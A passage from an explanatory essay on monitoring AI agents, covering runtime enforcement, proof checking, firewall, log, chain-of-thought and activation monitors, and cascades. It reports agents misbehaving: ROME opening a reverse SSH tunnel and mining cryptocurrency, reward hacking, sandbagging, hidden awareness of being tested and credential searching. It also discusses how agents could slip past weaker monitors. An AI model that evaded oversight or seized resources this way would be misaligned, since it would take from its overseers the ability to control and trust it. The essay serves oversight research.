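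An AI agent is far larger than a short script, and a cautious checker would probably have to refuse it. The agent computes its next command from billions of learned numbers, and nothing in the code that does this limits what the command can be. Advance inspection is therefore much better suited to the short scripts an agent writes than to the agent itself.

Cohen pointed out a different weakness in checkers that look for known dangers. Every virus can be caught by some detection scheme, but someone who knows the scheme can write a virus that avoids it. Later researchers showed that for some viruses that rewrite themselves as they spread, no detector can catch every version without also flagging harmless programs. Cohen suggested reporting events that are rare in normal use, an idea also found in monitors that learn from data, but he warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay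 below it.

### Stopping a program while it runs

A monitor can check a program's actions as it runs much more easily than it can predict them. No general method can determine whether a script will ever connect to an unlisted address, but when the script tries to, the retailer's gateway only has to compare that address with the two listed ones.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied a monitor of this kind, which observes a program's actions one at a time and can intervene only by halting the program. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, a term computer scientists use more narrowly than the everyday word "safety". A rule is a safety property if every violation happens by some definite point, after which nothing the program does can put it right.

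To state this exactly, write an execution σ as the sequence of actions that the program takes, which may go on forever. Let *P* be the set of executions that the rule permits. Then *P* is a safety property if

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ σ has a finite prefix τ such that τρ ∉ *P* for every continuation ρ.

The prefix τ is everything the program did up to and including the violation. A bad prefix stays bad however the execution continues.

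The condition follows because the monitor has access only to the history so far. If a program has not yet complied with the rule but still might, halting it may stop a program that was about to comply, while waiting may allow a violation that the monitor can't reverse. The monitor can avoid both mistakes only if every violation shows up in the history and no later action can undo it. Basin (2012) states Schneider's finding as two conditions: the sequence of actions is enough to judge compliance, and nothing bad ever happens on a prefix of an acceptable execution.

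The retailer might want all four of the following rules, but a monitor that can only halt the agent can enforce just one.

| Rule | Enforceable by halting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never connect to an unlisted address | Yes | No later action can undo the connection |
| Eventually delete temporary copies of customer records | No | The agent could always delete them later |
| Reveal nothing about any individual customer | No | It depends on how the summary would have looked with different data |
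| Have no ambition | No | Two agents can take the same actions for different reasons |

If a monitor halts the agent before it has deleted the records, the agent will never delete them. Later work proved that monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert their own can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Such a monitor could delete the records itself when the agent finished. Anthropic's classifier has part of this ability, since it can block one action and let the agent continue.

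A monitor can't enforce the rule about individual customers by examining the agent's actions alone. If a region has only one customer, its sales total is that customer's spending, but the figure in the summary doesn't show how many customers it covers. The retailer can replace the rule with a stricter one, such as "save no total for a region with fewer than ten customers", which a monitor can enforce if it can look up the number of customers.

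### The data task as an automaton

Schneider described his monitors as automata, which are simple machines with a set of states, a starting state and a table giving the next state for each permitted action. If the program attempts an action the table has no entry for, the monitor halts the program.

The rule against unlisted addresses needs one state. Every action except an unlisted connection leads back to that state, and an unlisted connection has no entry. A second state lets the monitor remember an earlier action. For example, the retailer might add a rule that forbids all outside connections, even to listed addresses, once the agent has opened a file containing passwords.

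| Action the agent attempts | No password file opened yet | Password file already opened |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sales database | Allow | Allow |
| Save to the shared folder | Allow | Allow |
| Connect to a listed address | Allow | Halt |
| Connect to an unlisted address | Halt | Halt |
| Open a file containing passwords | Allow and change state | Allow |

If the agent fetches exchange rates from a listed address, opens the configuration file and then saves its summary, the monitor lets it finish. If the agent opens the configuration file before fetching the rates, the monitor halts it when it tries to connect. To apply this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the file. It doesn't have to estimate the agent's intelligence or goals.

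The automaton enforces only the rule it contains. The agent could still save a password in the shared folder, because the retailer didn't write a rule against that.

Nobody can write a table of this kind for "no ambition". An agent that copies a password to replace its expired login and an agent that copies it to keep a way back in may produce identical sequences of actions, and the automaton has to treat identical sequences alike. This is a stronger reason than convenience for leaving motive out of the definition of capability-seeking. To enforce anything, the retailer must restate the rule as a list: no requests for administrator rights, no new accounts, no copies of credentials, no programs started on other machines. Each item is a safety property. But the list is not equivalent to the original rule, because it will stop the honest agent with the expired login and allow an ambitious one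 that gets what it wants by a method not listed.

Schneider's monitor also has to check each action before it takes effect. The gateway does, since all outside traffic passes through it. A monitor that reviews shell commands may not. If the agent writes a long script and then runs it, the monitor receives one command, and to judge that command it has to predict everything the script will do before it runs. Cohen proved that problem undecidable. The retailer can avoid it by placing monitors where effects occur, such as the database, the file system and the network, instead of where the agent issues instructions.

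### Making the agent prove its work is safe

A weak checker can verify a much stronger system's work if the work comes with a proof. As with Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube, finding a proof may take great ability, but checking one takes very little, because each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules.

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed this into a method called proof-carrying code. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run a program on the computer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer works out from the program itself what statement the proof must establish, then checks the proof line by line, so the owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program. If somebody alters the program before it arrives, the required statement changes too, and the old proof either fails or shows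 that the altered program also obeys the policy.

In the data task, the agent would write its script for totalling the sales and attach a proof that the script connects only to the two listed addresses, whatever the database contains. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary script is safe. The agent has the difficult job of finding a proof, and the checker refuses any script without a valid one. The agent will fail to find proofs for some safe scripts, and the retailer won't be able to use those scripts.

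Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends the method to general AI. Even a system whose workings nobody understands would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. However intelligent the system becomes, it "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". This applies Szabo's argument about encryption in a way that would let a simple guard check the actions of a far more capable system.

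The proofs' weak point is the description of the world they rely on. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are permissible. Engineers already have such models for network connections and memory, but nobody has one for the retailer's staff, and no theorem will show whether they would have agreed to the request for administrator rights.

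### What the proofs of 2026 cover

The main objection to proofs of this kind used to be the amount of work they required. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs on a computer can reach. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that proving it meets its specification took years of expert work. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, reasonably at the time, that such techniques were available only for highly restricted programs, and named train scheduling as a use.

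AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. They turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, Claude wrote a proof, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified it. Each proof covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes, while a fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries.

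In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports that the work produced that many lines. It took a few weeks. No one will ever need to read them all, because a small, simple checker can verify them. The project is the best evidence so far that such a checker can reliably judge more AI work than people could.

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each one, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of one type of chip and of Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Claude also had to patch some of the bugs it found, and Anthropic is publishing specifications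 for targets that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes rather than a random sample.

The property being checked matters more to the retailer than any of these conditions. A script could copy customer records to a stranger without crashing and still satisfy a no-crash specification.

Proofs of more relevant properties do exist. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the main software library behind the messaging service Signal. They proved, among other things, that the secrecy and authentication guarantees of Signal's protocol hold for the library's machine code. Their 6.5 million lines of checked proof rest on about 26,000 lines that define the desired properties and the processor's behaviour. People have to trust only this smaller part, but it is still about three times the length of seL4.

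For monitoring an agent, proving something about the system that contains it may be more useful than proving something about the agent itself. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that the seL4 kernel, on a widely used family of processors, prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, this establishes that the kernel isolates the applications running on it, subject to a published list of assumptions. The proof does not depend on what an application is or how capable it is, so it would also apply to an AI agent. This partly answers Dai's objection about flaws in security software, but not the one about persuasion.

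### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the conclusion is what people wanted to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, argue that getting these two things right is now the hard part, because AI can write the proofs.

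In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude returned a model very close to one in the appendix of a well-known paper on the underlying method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

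The conclusion can go wrong as well. In another test, researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated the claim into formal language but specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In the data task, an agent could likewise prove, accidentally or deliberately, that its script makes no unlisted connections provided that the settings file is empty, when the file is never empty. The proof would be valid, and the checker would accept it.

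Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. Necula's method partly defends against this, because the computer's owner writes the policy and the owner's software works out the statement to be proved. The retailer should do the same and never let the agent choose what it has to prove. People who understand the retailer's business still need to write the policy correctly.

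A proof about a program can also miss errors in the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes tests of a verified version of zlib, a common tool for compressing files. The program had been proved correct in Lean, the proof language that the Signal project also used. The tests found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs in order to run, which the proof did not cover.

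### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most of what an agent reads and writes comes with no proof. The retailer might want a filter that reads the agent's instructions and summaries and blocks the harmful ones, and might prefer a small one to save money. Ball and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this arrangement can fail in a way that no design can fix.

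Ball and colleagues make three assumptions. The filter has less computing power than the model it guards. It has only black-box access, which means it can examine the model's inputs and outputs but not the calculations in between. And the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, so some problems are infeasible for anyone with limited computing power. Under these assumptions, there can be models for which no such filter reliably separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and filtering the model's answers can face the same limit. They conclude that developers can't make a system safe by putting all the intelligence in the model and all the judgement in a filter outside it.

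Szabo had hoped that problems like these would protect a simple guard from a clever attacker, but here they work against the guard. Ball and colleagues' result is also more relevant to narrow monitors than undecidability is. Cohen's proof applies equally to weak and strong detectors, because no amount of computing power makes an undecidable question decidable. The barrier that Ball and colleagues found depends on the gap between the filter and the model, which supports Bengio's view that a guard has to be at least as capable as the agent it watches.

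But like Cohen, they prove that bad cases exist, not that such cases are common. Experiments would have to show whether weak judges fail against the models people actually use. Their result also concerns filters that have to recognise harmful content, and not every monitor does. The retailer's gateway can refuse a connection to an unlisted address without understanding the message. It helps much less with the two listed addresses and the shared folder, where the agent has permission to send text and only the content could reveal a problem. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity would have more information, and the impossibility result doesn't cover it because that result assumes black-box access.

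## What can a simple monitor see?

The retailer's monitor could watch what the retailer's computers do, which commands the agent gives, what the agent writes while it reasons, or the internal activity of the model behind the agent. Each successive option gives more direct evidence of the agent's reasons, but it also makes the retailer more dependent on the company that runs the model, because only that company can read the model's internal activity.

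The copied password would leave a different trace at each level.

| Evidence | What it contains when the agent copies the password |
|---|---|
| Machine activity | A program opened a configuration file, and someone later logged in with the password |
| Actions | The command that copied the password, alongside the retailer's instructions |
| Written reasoning | Perhaps a sentence about an expired login, or one about getting back in later |
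| Internal activity | Thousands of numbers, which may resemble a pattern from earlier cases of cheating |

### Machine activity

Most companies already run security software that records network connections, logins, new accounts and computing load. It works the same way whether a person, a virus or an AI agent is responsible. Some of its rules are fixed, like the gateway's list of two addresses. Others compare activity with its normal level and raise an alarm when

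*x* > *μ* + *kσ*,

where *x* is the latest measurement, *μ* is the usual average, *σ* is the standard deviation (how much the measurement normally varies) and *k* is a number that the staff choose. If the agent normally sends 2 megabytes an hour with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the retailer sets *k* to 4, the alarm goes off above 4 megabytes. A lower *k* catches more and raises more false alarms. Either way the check costs almost nothing, since the computer only has to compare two numbers.

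Software of this kind detected one of the clearest cases so far of an agent seeking computing power. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a coding agent, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Each task ran in its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and each sandbox had its own network access rules.

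*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that one morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the company's internal resources, and others were traffic patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed that someone had misconfigured the network controls or broken in from outside, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs.

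The team then matched the times of the alerts against its system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. In the most striking episode, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a type of remote-access connection, from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had also used graphics chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no request for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

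Both acts fit the definition of capability-seeking, since the agent gained access and computing power beyond its task. They are weaker evidence for Omohundro's drives, because the team calls them "instrumental side effects" of training but doesn't explain what goal a coding agent would advance by mining cryptocurrency. The team's account also omits the number of episodes, so the case provides no detection rate for the firewall. Any episodes that produced ordinary-looking traffic would have gone unnoticed.

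The firewall worked without any information about ROME's reasoning, because the traffic would have been suspicious coming from any program. This generality also slowed the response, because the alerts identified servers rather than an agent. Staff first looked for the wrong culprit, and later runs set off more alerts in the meantime. A monitor for computing load might have missed the mining, because servers that train AI are normally busy and a chip mining coins at full power looks much like one training a model.

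Login records have a similar weakness, because they attribute activity to accounts. If the retailer's agent logs in with the password it copied, the database will record a visit by the password's owner. The retailer could look for logins at unusual hours or from unfamiliar programs, but an agent that works during the day on the usual machine would not stand out.

Decoys can make such records easier to interpret. The retailer could put a false password in the configuration file and raise an alarm whenever anyone tries to log in with it. This is a simple version of Bostrom's fake network port, and it should likewise cause few false alarms. Opening the file shouldn't trigger the alarm, since an agent that searches a folder for legitimate reasons may open every file in it. Even then, an honest agent with an expired login might try the decoy, so the alarm would show that the agent had gone beyond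 its task but not why. It would also miss any agent that never found the decoy or didn't need a password.

### Actions

The agent's logs contained the explanation for the firewall's alerts from the start. A monitor that reads those logs as the agent works can connect a suspicious act to its task, which a firewall can't do.

ROME's developers already had automatic checks on agents' work. When they collected example runs for training, a language model checked whether each run addressed the assigned problem, and a simulator replayed the run to see whether it passed the tests. Experts also inspected a sample of the runs for safety and other issues. Most of this effort went into checking that an agent had done its task, whereas a monitor for capability-seeking has to check that the agent did nothing else.

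To do this, the monitor needs a written specification. The retailer's specification might permit reading the sales database, forbid using any credentials except the agent's own, and treat requests for wider access as suspicious. The monitor takes the specification, the retailer's instructions and the log so far, and gives each action or each whole run a score from 0 to 100. The retailer picks the score that sets off an alarm. Some monitors of this type approve actions one at a time before they run, as the Claude Code classifier does, and others review the log afterwards.

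The easiest way to build a monitor is to give a general-purpose language model the specification as instructions. Developers can also train a dedicated classifier, but they need many examples of bad behaviour, and real breaches are rare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a conversation filter that Anthropic trained on artificial examples instead. Language models generated these examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the model with the filter took 23.7% more computation.

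After the ROME incident, Alibaba's team built an automated system to create artificial examples for agents. The system planted hazards in ordinary coding work, for instance by nudging an agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team also produced matching runs in which the agent stayed within its limits, and used these clean runs to train ROME to behave better. A monitor's developers need logs of both kinds of run.

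Artificial examples cover only what their designers thought of, so developers need other tests too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for failures. OpenAI had good reason to audit real traffic. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had produced new kinds of failure that tests before release had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

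A good test score also doesn't help with agents that aren't connected to the monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and check coverage separately from capability. A company would have to show that it monitors agents everywhere it uses them internally (coverage) and that its monitors would detect a rogue agent operating inside the company (capability). Suppose a monitor detects 95% of serious breaches by the agents it covers, but covers only 60% of a company's agents. If breaches are equally common among all the agents, the company will detect 57% of serious breaches. Companies often build monitors from their own internal models, so the monitors are narrow only in purpose, and the evaluators would also check whether they deserve trust.

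In results from 2026, monitors detected most misconduct but raised many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models checked agents' logs for reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task through a shortcut instead of doing the work. GPT-5 caught 98% of cases but missed some subtle ones. However, three in five alarms were false. If misconduct were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 16 would be real.

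The auditors did less well on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. They detected 71–81% of artificial cases. Sandbagging is hard to detect with any monitor that reads actions, because an agent that fails on purpose can leave the same log as one that tried its best.

Reading logs closely is also expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how the evaluation group METR investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The AI agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board. METR used AI models for much of the reading. It repeatedly asked OpenAI for more capacity, going from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and spent roughly $400,000. It also worried about whether these models were giving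 a true account of what the agents had done.

That comes to about $300 per transcript, ignoring the message board. An investigation has to reread the same logs many times, so a monitor that reads each action once would cost far less. But the monitor would have far more to read. A separate investigation by Anthropic covered 481 million transcripts, which would have cost more than $140 billion at METR's price.

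A written specification covers only the problems that someone thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to get around this. Reasoning models read real conversations, use people's responses to detect that an AI has done something wrong, and then diagnose the fault. This can reveal problems that nobody had listed, but it depends on a user noticing and reacting. If the retailer's agent delivers a correct summary and quietly keeps a password, the staff will probably respond as if nothing is wrong.

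### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor can read this text along with the log of actions. The monitor's program and specification may otherwise stay the same, so the main extra work is processing the additional text.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can distinguish cases that look the same from actions alone. Before copying the password, an honest agent might write "my login has expired", while one trying to keep a way back in might write "this will be useful later". *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, tested this and found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. The researchers judged most leading models of the time to be fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor this way.

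The method works only if the reasoning is readable and reasonably complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for each requirement. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Clear reasoning that omits the decisive step would score well on legibility but badly on coverage.

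The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wrote instructions that let any capable language model score both. They checked that the scores changed when they deliberately damaged samples of reasoning, then tested several leading models on difficult problems. The models scored highly. Emmons and colleagues point out that their method measures how readable reasoning is by default, and that developers need separate tests for models that deliberately try to mislead.

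Models have little obvious reason to write down anything incriminating. The best argument that they will is that some tasks are too hard to do without writing. Most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper to multiply two long ones. Similarly, a model could probably copy a password without written reasoning, but it might need a written plan to take over a server, hide the traces and keep several copies of itself running.

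*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) builds on this argument. It requires only that a model can't do dangerous work without writing something a monitor can recognise. The written reasoning can be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer, and the model can do harmless work with hidden reasoning. The argument could fail if a model produced no written reasoning or reasoned in a code the monitor couldn't read. Even then, developers might be able to recover readable reasoning with a separate AI system.

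The argument therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that amount is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The high scores that Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 were for older models and may not hold for these.

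In a passage reproduced in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI wrote that if future generations declined in the same way, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current systems. It was investigating whether it could reverse the decline, and whether monitors that read internal activity could take over some of the work. Training can also make reasoning misleading while leaving it readable, which is a separate problem from models writing down less of their reasoning.

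### Internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the model's text. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *h* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ.

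If the score *s* is above a threshold *t*, the probe raises an alarm.

Developers find the weights from examples. One way is to record the activations while a model cheats and while it works honestly, average each group, and subtract the honest average from the cheating one. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) during cheating and (1, 2) during honest work. The weights are then (2, −1). The cheating average scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the honest average scores 0, so the developers might set the threshold halfway between, at 2.5. A new case with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4 and sets off the alarm.

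A real model has many more activations, but the calculation is the same. It takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. A separate language model would have to process the whole log.

In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used this subtraction on simple artificial coding examples to find an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. To check that the signal wasn't just a quirk of those examples, Goodfire looked for the passages of internet text that produced it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test instead of in ordinary use. Another was about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Neither resembles a coding exercise, which is good evidence that the signal has something to do with cheating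 in general.

Goodfire's probes caught cases of reward hacking that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and they also worked well on data outside their training set. In three leading open models on three common tests for agents, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Its definition was broad and included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution, so these figures are not rates of serious misconduct. Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internal activity, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

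Cheating on a test is different from capability-seeking, so a probe for stolen credentials would need its own examples. Even with them, it could only detect what the model's activations represent. If the retailer's agent has sincerely mistaken someone else's password for its own replacement login, its activations may not represent any wrongdoing. A rule against using that password would still stop the agent.

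Most of the probes that companies have developed for everyday use are aimed at misuse by people, and look for signs that a model is helping someone with an attack. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a recent example, which applies one fixed policy on computer attacks to one particular model. Whether it would work in other deployed systems is still unknown. The probe learned from labels supplied by another language model. Training and evaluation both excluded any stretch of text without a label, so the probe's measured accuracy doesn't cover such text. The paper also leaves open how the probe would perform against a model that was itself trying to avoid detection, which is the case that matters most for stopping an escape.

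*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is by researchers who worked with Google on adding probes to user-facing versions of Gemini. They found that existing probes trained on short texts tended to fail on long ones, so they designed new types to handle them. The probes were again meant to stop people from misusing the model, but handling long texts is at least as important for monitoring agents, whose logs can be millions of tokens long.

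### Combining cheap and expensive monitors

A probe that costs almost nothing can check everything and pass only the suspect cases to a more expensive classifier. This arrangement is called a cascade. If the probe costs *c*₁ per case, the classifier costs *c*₂, and the probe passes on a share *p* of cases, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

Anthropic's 2025 conversation filter increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% because it checked every conversation. If a probe that used almost no compute had passed only 5% of conversations to an equally demanding filter, the increase would have been about 1.2%.

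The saving comes with some loss of detection. In the usual design, the second stage receives only the cases that the first stage flags, so the overall detection rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the share of its correct flags that the second stage confirms. In Claude Code's classifier, for example, the second stage confirmed only about 89% of the over-eager actions that the first had caught. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, even though it will then pass on many harmless cases.

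*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's later work on filtering conversations, tested a cascade that begins with a linear probe. The researchers trained the probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they were protecting, and using more than a quarter of their training data didn't help. On its own, the probe resisted people's attempts to get past it nearly as well as separate language-model classifiers did. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than they did, a serious drawback for a filter that also has to serve chemists and biologists.

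Combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe selected which conversations went to the second stage, which averaged the probe's score with the classifier's. Suppose the probe gives a conversation +3, where anything above zero counts as harmful, and the classifier gives it −1. The average is +1, so the system blocks the conversation even though the classifier alone would have allowed it.

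Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic found that their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. If one monitor is wrong about the retailer's permissions, a second that uses the same log might not help much, but one that uses different evidence could. However, Anthropic tested this on people trying to misuse a model, and the errors may not be as independent when an agent acts on its own.

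OpenAI uses a longer cascade to watch its own agents. In the version it described in October 2026, activation probes run first, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. The system now covers every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Covering training runs matters because ROME misbehaved during training. However, only the first layer is a simple program. The investigative agent has a goal and presumably some tools, so by Omohundro's argument it could need watching too.

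### Turning activations into sentences

A probe produces one score for one question that its developers chose in advance. A method that put a model's internal activity into words could reveal things that nobody had thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one at Anthropic. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under examination:

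1. The verbaliser takes a set of activations, *h*, and writes a description in ordinary language.
2. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to recreate the activations, producing an estimate *ĥ*.
3. Training rewards both models for making *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*.

The reconstructor receives only the description, so the verbaliser has to include enough information for it to recover the numbers. But training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

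Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to examine the model and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic confirmed these findings by independent methods. A monitor that read only the log and the chain of thought would have had no direct evidence of that belief. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The agents that could use these descriptions did better than those that couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data.

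By December 2026, Anthropic was monitoring models in use with systems based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey announced that the interpretability team would concentrate on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, and gave as one reason that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Lindsey also wrote that the translation tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

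They are also much less simple than the monitor originally proposed. The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the model it describes, so running it takes far more compute than calculating a weighted sum, and people can't check its workings any more easily than those of the original model. If it produced a sentence about keeping the retailer's password for later, the staff would have a good reason to stop the agent and investigate, but they would need to change the password even if it produced nothing suspicious.

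## Can a weaker monitor keep up with a stronger system that hides?

Most of the agents that companies have caught so far were not hiding. ROME's traffic set off an ordinary firewall, and the Claude Code agent that searched for other credentials did so in commands anyone could read. An agent is much harder to catch when it is more capable than the monitor and is trying to avoid detection. The appeal of narrow monitors depends on whether they can still catch such an agent, because a monitor that has to match the agent's ability is expensive to run and hard to check.

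### The case for the weaker side

Noticing a break-in usually takes less skill than carrying one out. The retailer's agent might need original research to find an unknown flaw in the database software. But if it uses the flaw to create an administrator account, a program of a few lines can spot the new account by comparing today's list with yesterday's. Checking a proof is likewise easier than finding one, although here nobody has to write a proof. The argument only applies to acts with recognisable results, as gaining access often has. A deliberate error in a sales forecast may not have one.

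The number of steps in a plan also favours the monitor. Suppose a plan includes *k* steps that the monitor could recognise as bad, and the monitor detects each one with probability *d*. If its misses are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

A monitor that detects only 20% of bad steps would still raise an alarm on 89% of plans with ten bad steps, because it only has to detect one of them.

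In *Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, Halberstadt argues that a monitor can also act before the system finishes reasoning through a hard problem. A language model writes one token per pass, and reads its own earlier output to solve problems that are too hard for a single pass. Halberstadt assumes that no single pass will ever be superintelligent, that the model carries nothing between passes except the text, and that both will hold for larger systems built from several models. If so, a simpler model could read each piece of output before the system gets it back, and stop the system if the text seemed to be leading to harm.

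Halberstadt accepts that a superintelligent system could fool this verifier. But the system would first have to decide to do so, and that decision, like a decision to resist shutdown, would appear in text that the verifier reads before anything else happens. Halberstadt guessed that a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do the checking at almost no cost, and that even a verifier as capable as the model itself would only double the cost.

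### Objections to the verifier

One commenter thought all three assumptions were false. Even early models predicted the next token far better than people do, and choosing a token can involve a great deal of calculation. Developers were already giving models memory in several ways. A system can also store information in its surroundings, where it would be nearly impossible for people to trace, and its output may help train its successor. Halberstadt answered a similar point about tools by saying that everything still passes through the model as text, so the verifier can read it.

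Another commenter asked what unaligned behaviour, and the output leading up to it, would look like. Halberstadt gave the example of a plan to kill everyone, which a system would probably write in some kind of code to avoid being caught. Halberstadt argued that the system would first have to develop the code in front of the verifier, and that if it could invent one in a single pass, a verifier built on the same model would be able to tell. But the main attraction of the idea was that the verifier could be the weaker model, and a verifier built on the same model is not weaker.

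A third commenter asked how an older model could check a new drug for side effects that appear years later. The drug's formula might be only a few tokens long, but working out what it does might take more intelligence than the older model has. Halberstadt said that this violated the first assumption, and the commenter replied that this was why the assumption was bad.

The first commenter also pointed out that nobody knows how to reliably detect "unaligned behaviour", if that means more than behaviour that would embarrass a company. A monitor for capability-seeking avoids part of this problem, because it checks acts against a list of permissions and doesn't have to judge their effect on the world. It can still miss a plan whose parts each look harmless. The usual remedy is to judge the whole run instead of the latest action. Anthropic's internal monitor does this, according to the company's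 February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. But the monitor then has to work out what the parts add up to, and a weaker monitor is at the greatest disadvantage in that task.

In the formula above, *k* counts only the steps that the monitor could recognise. The monitor loses the advantage of having many chances to detect the agent if a more capable agent can find a plan for which *k* is zero.

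### Guards and Houdinis

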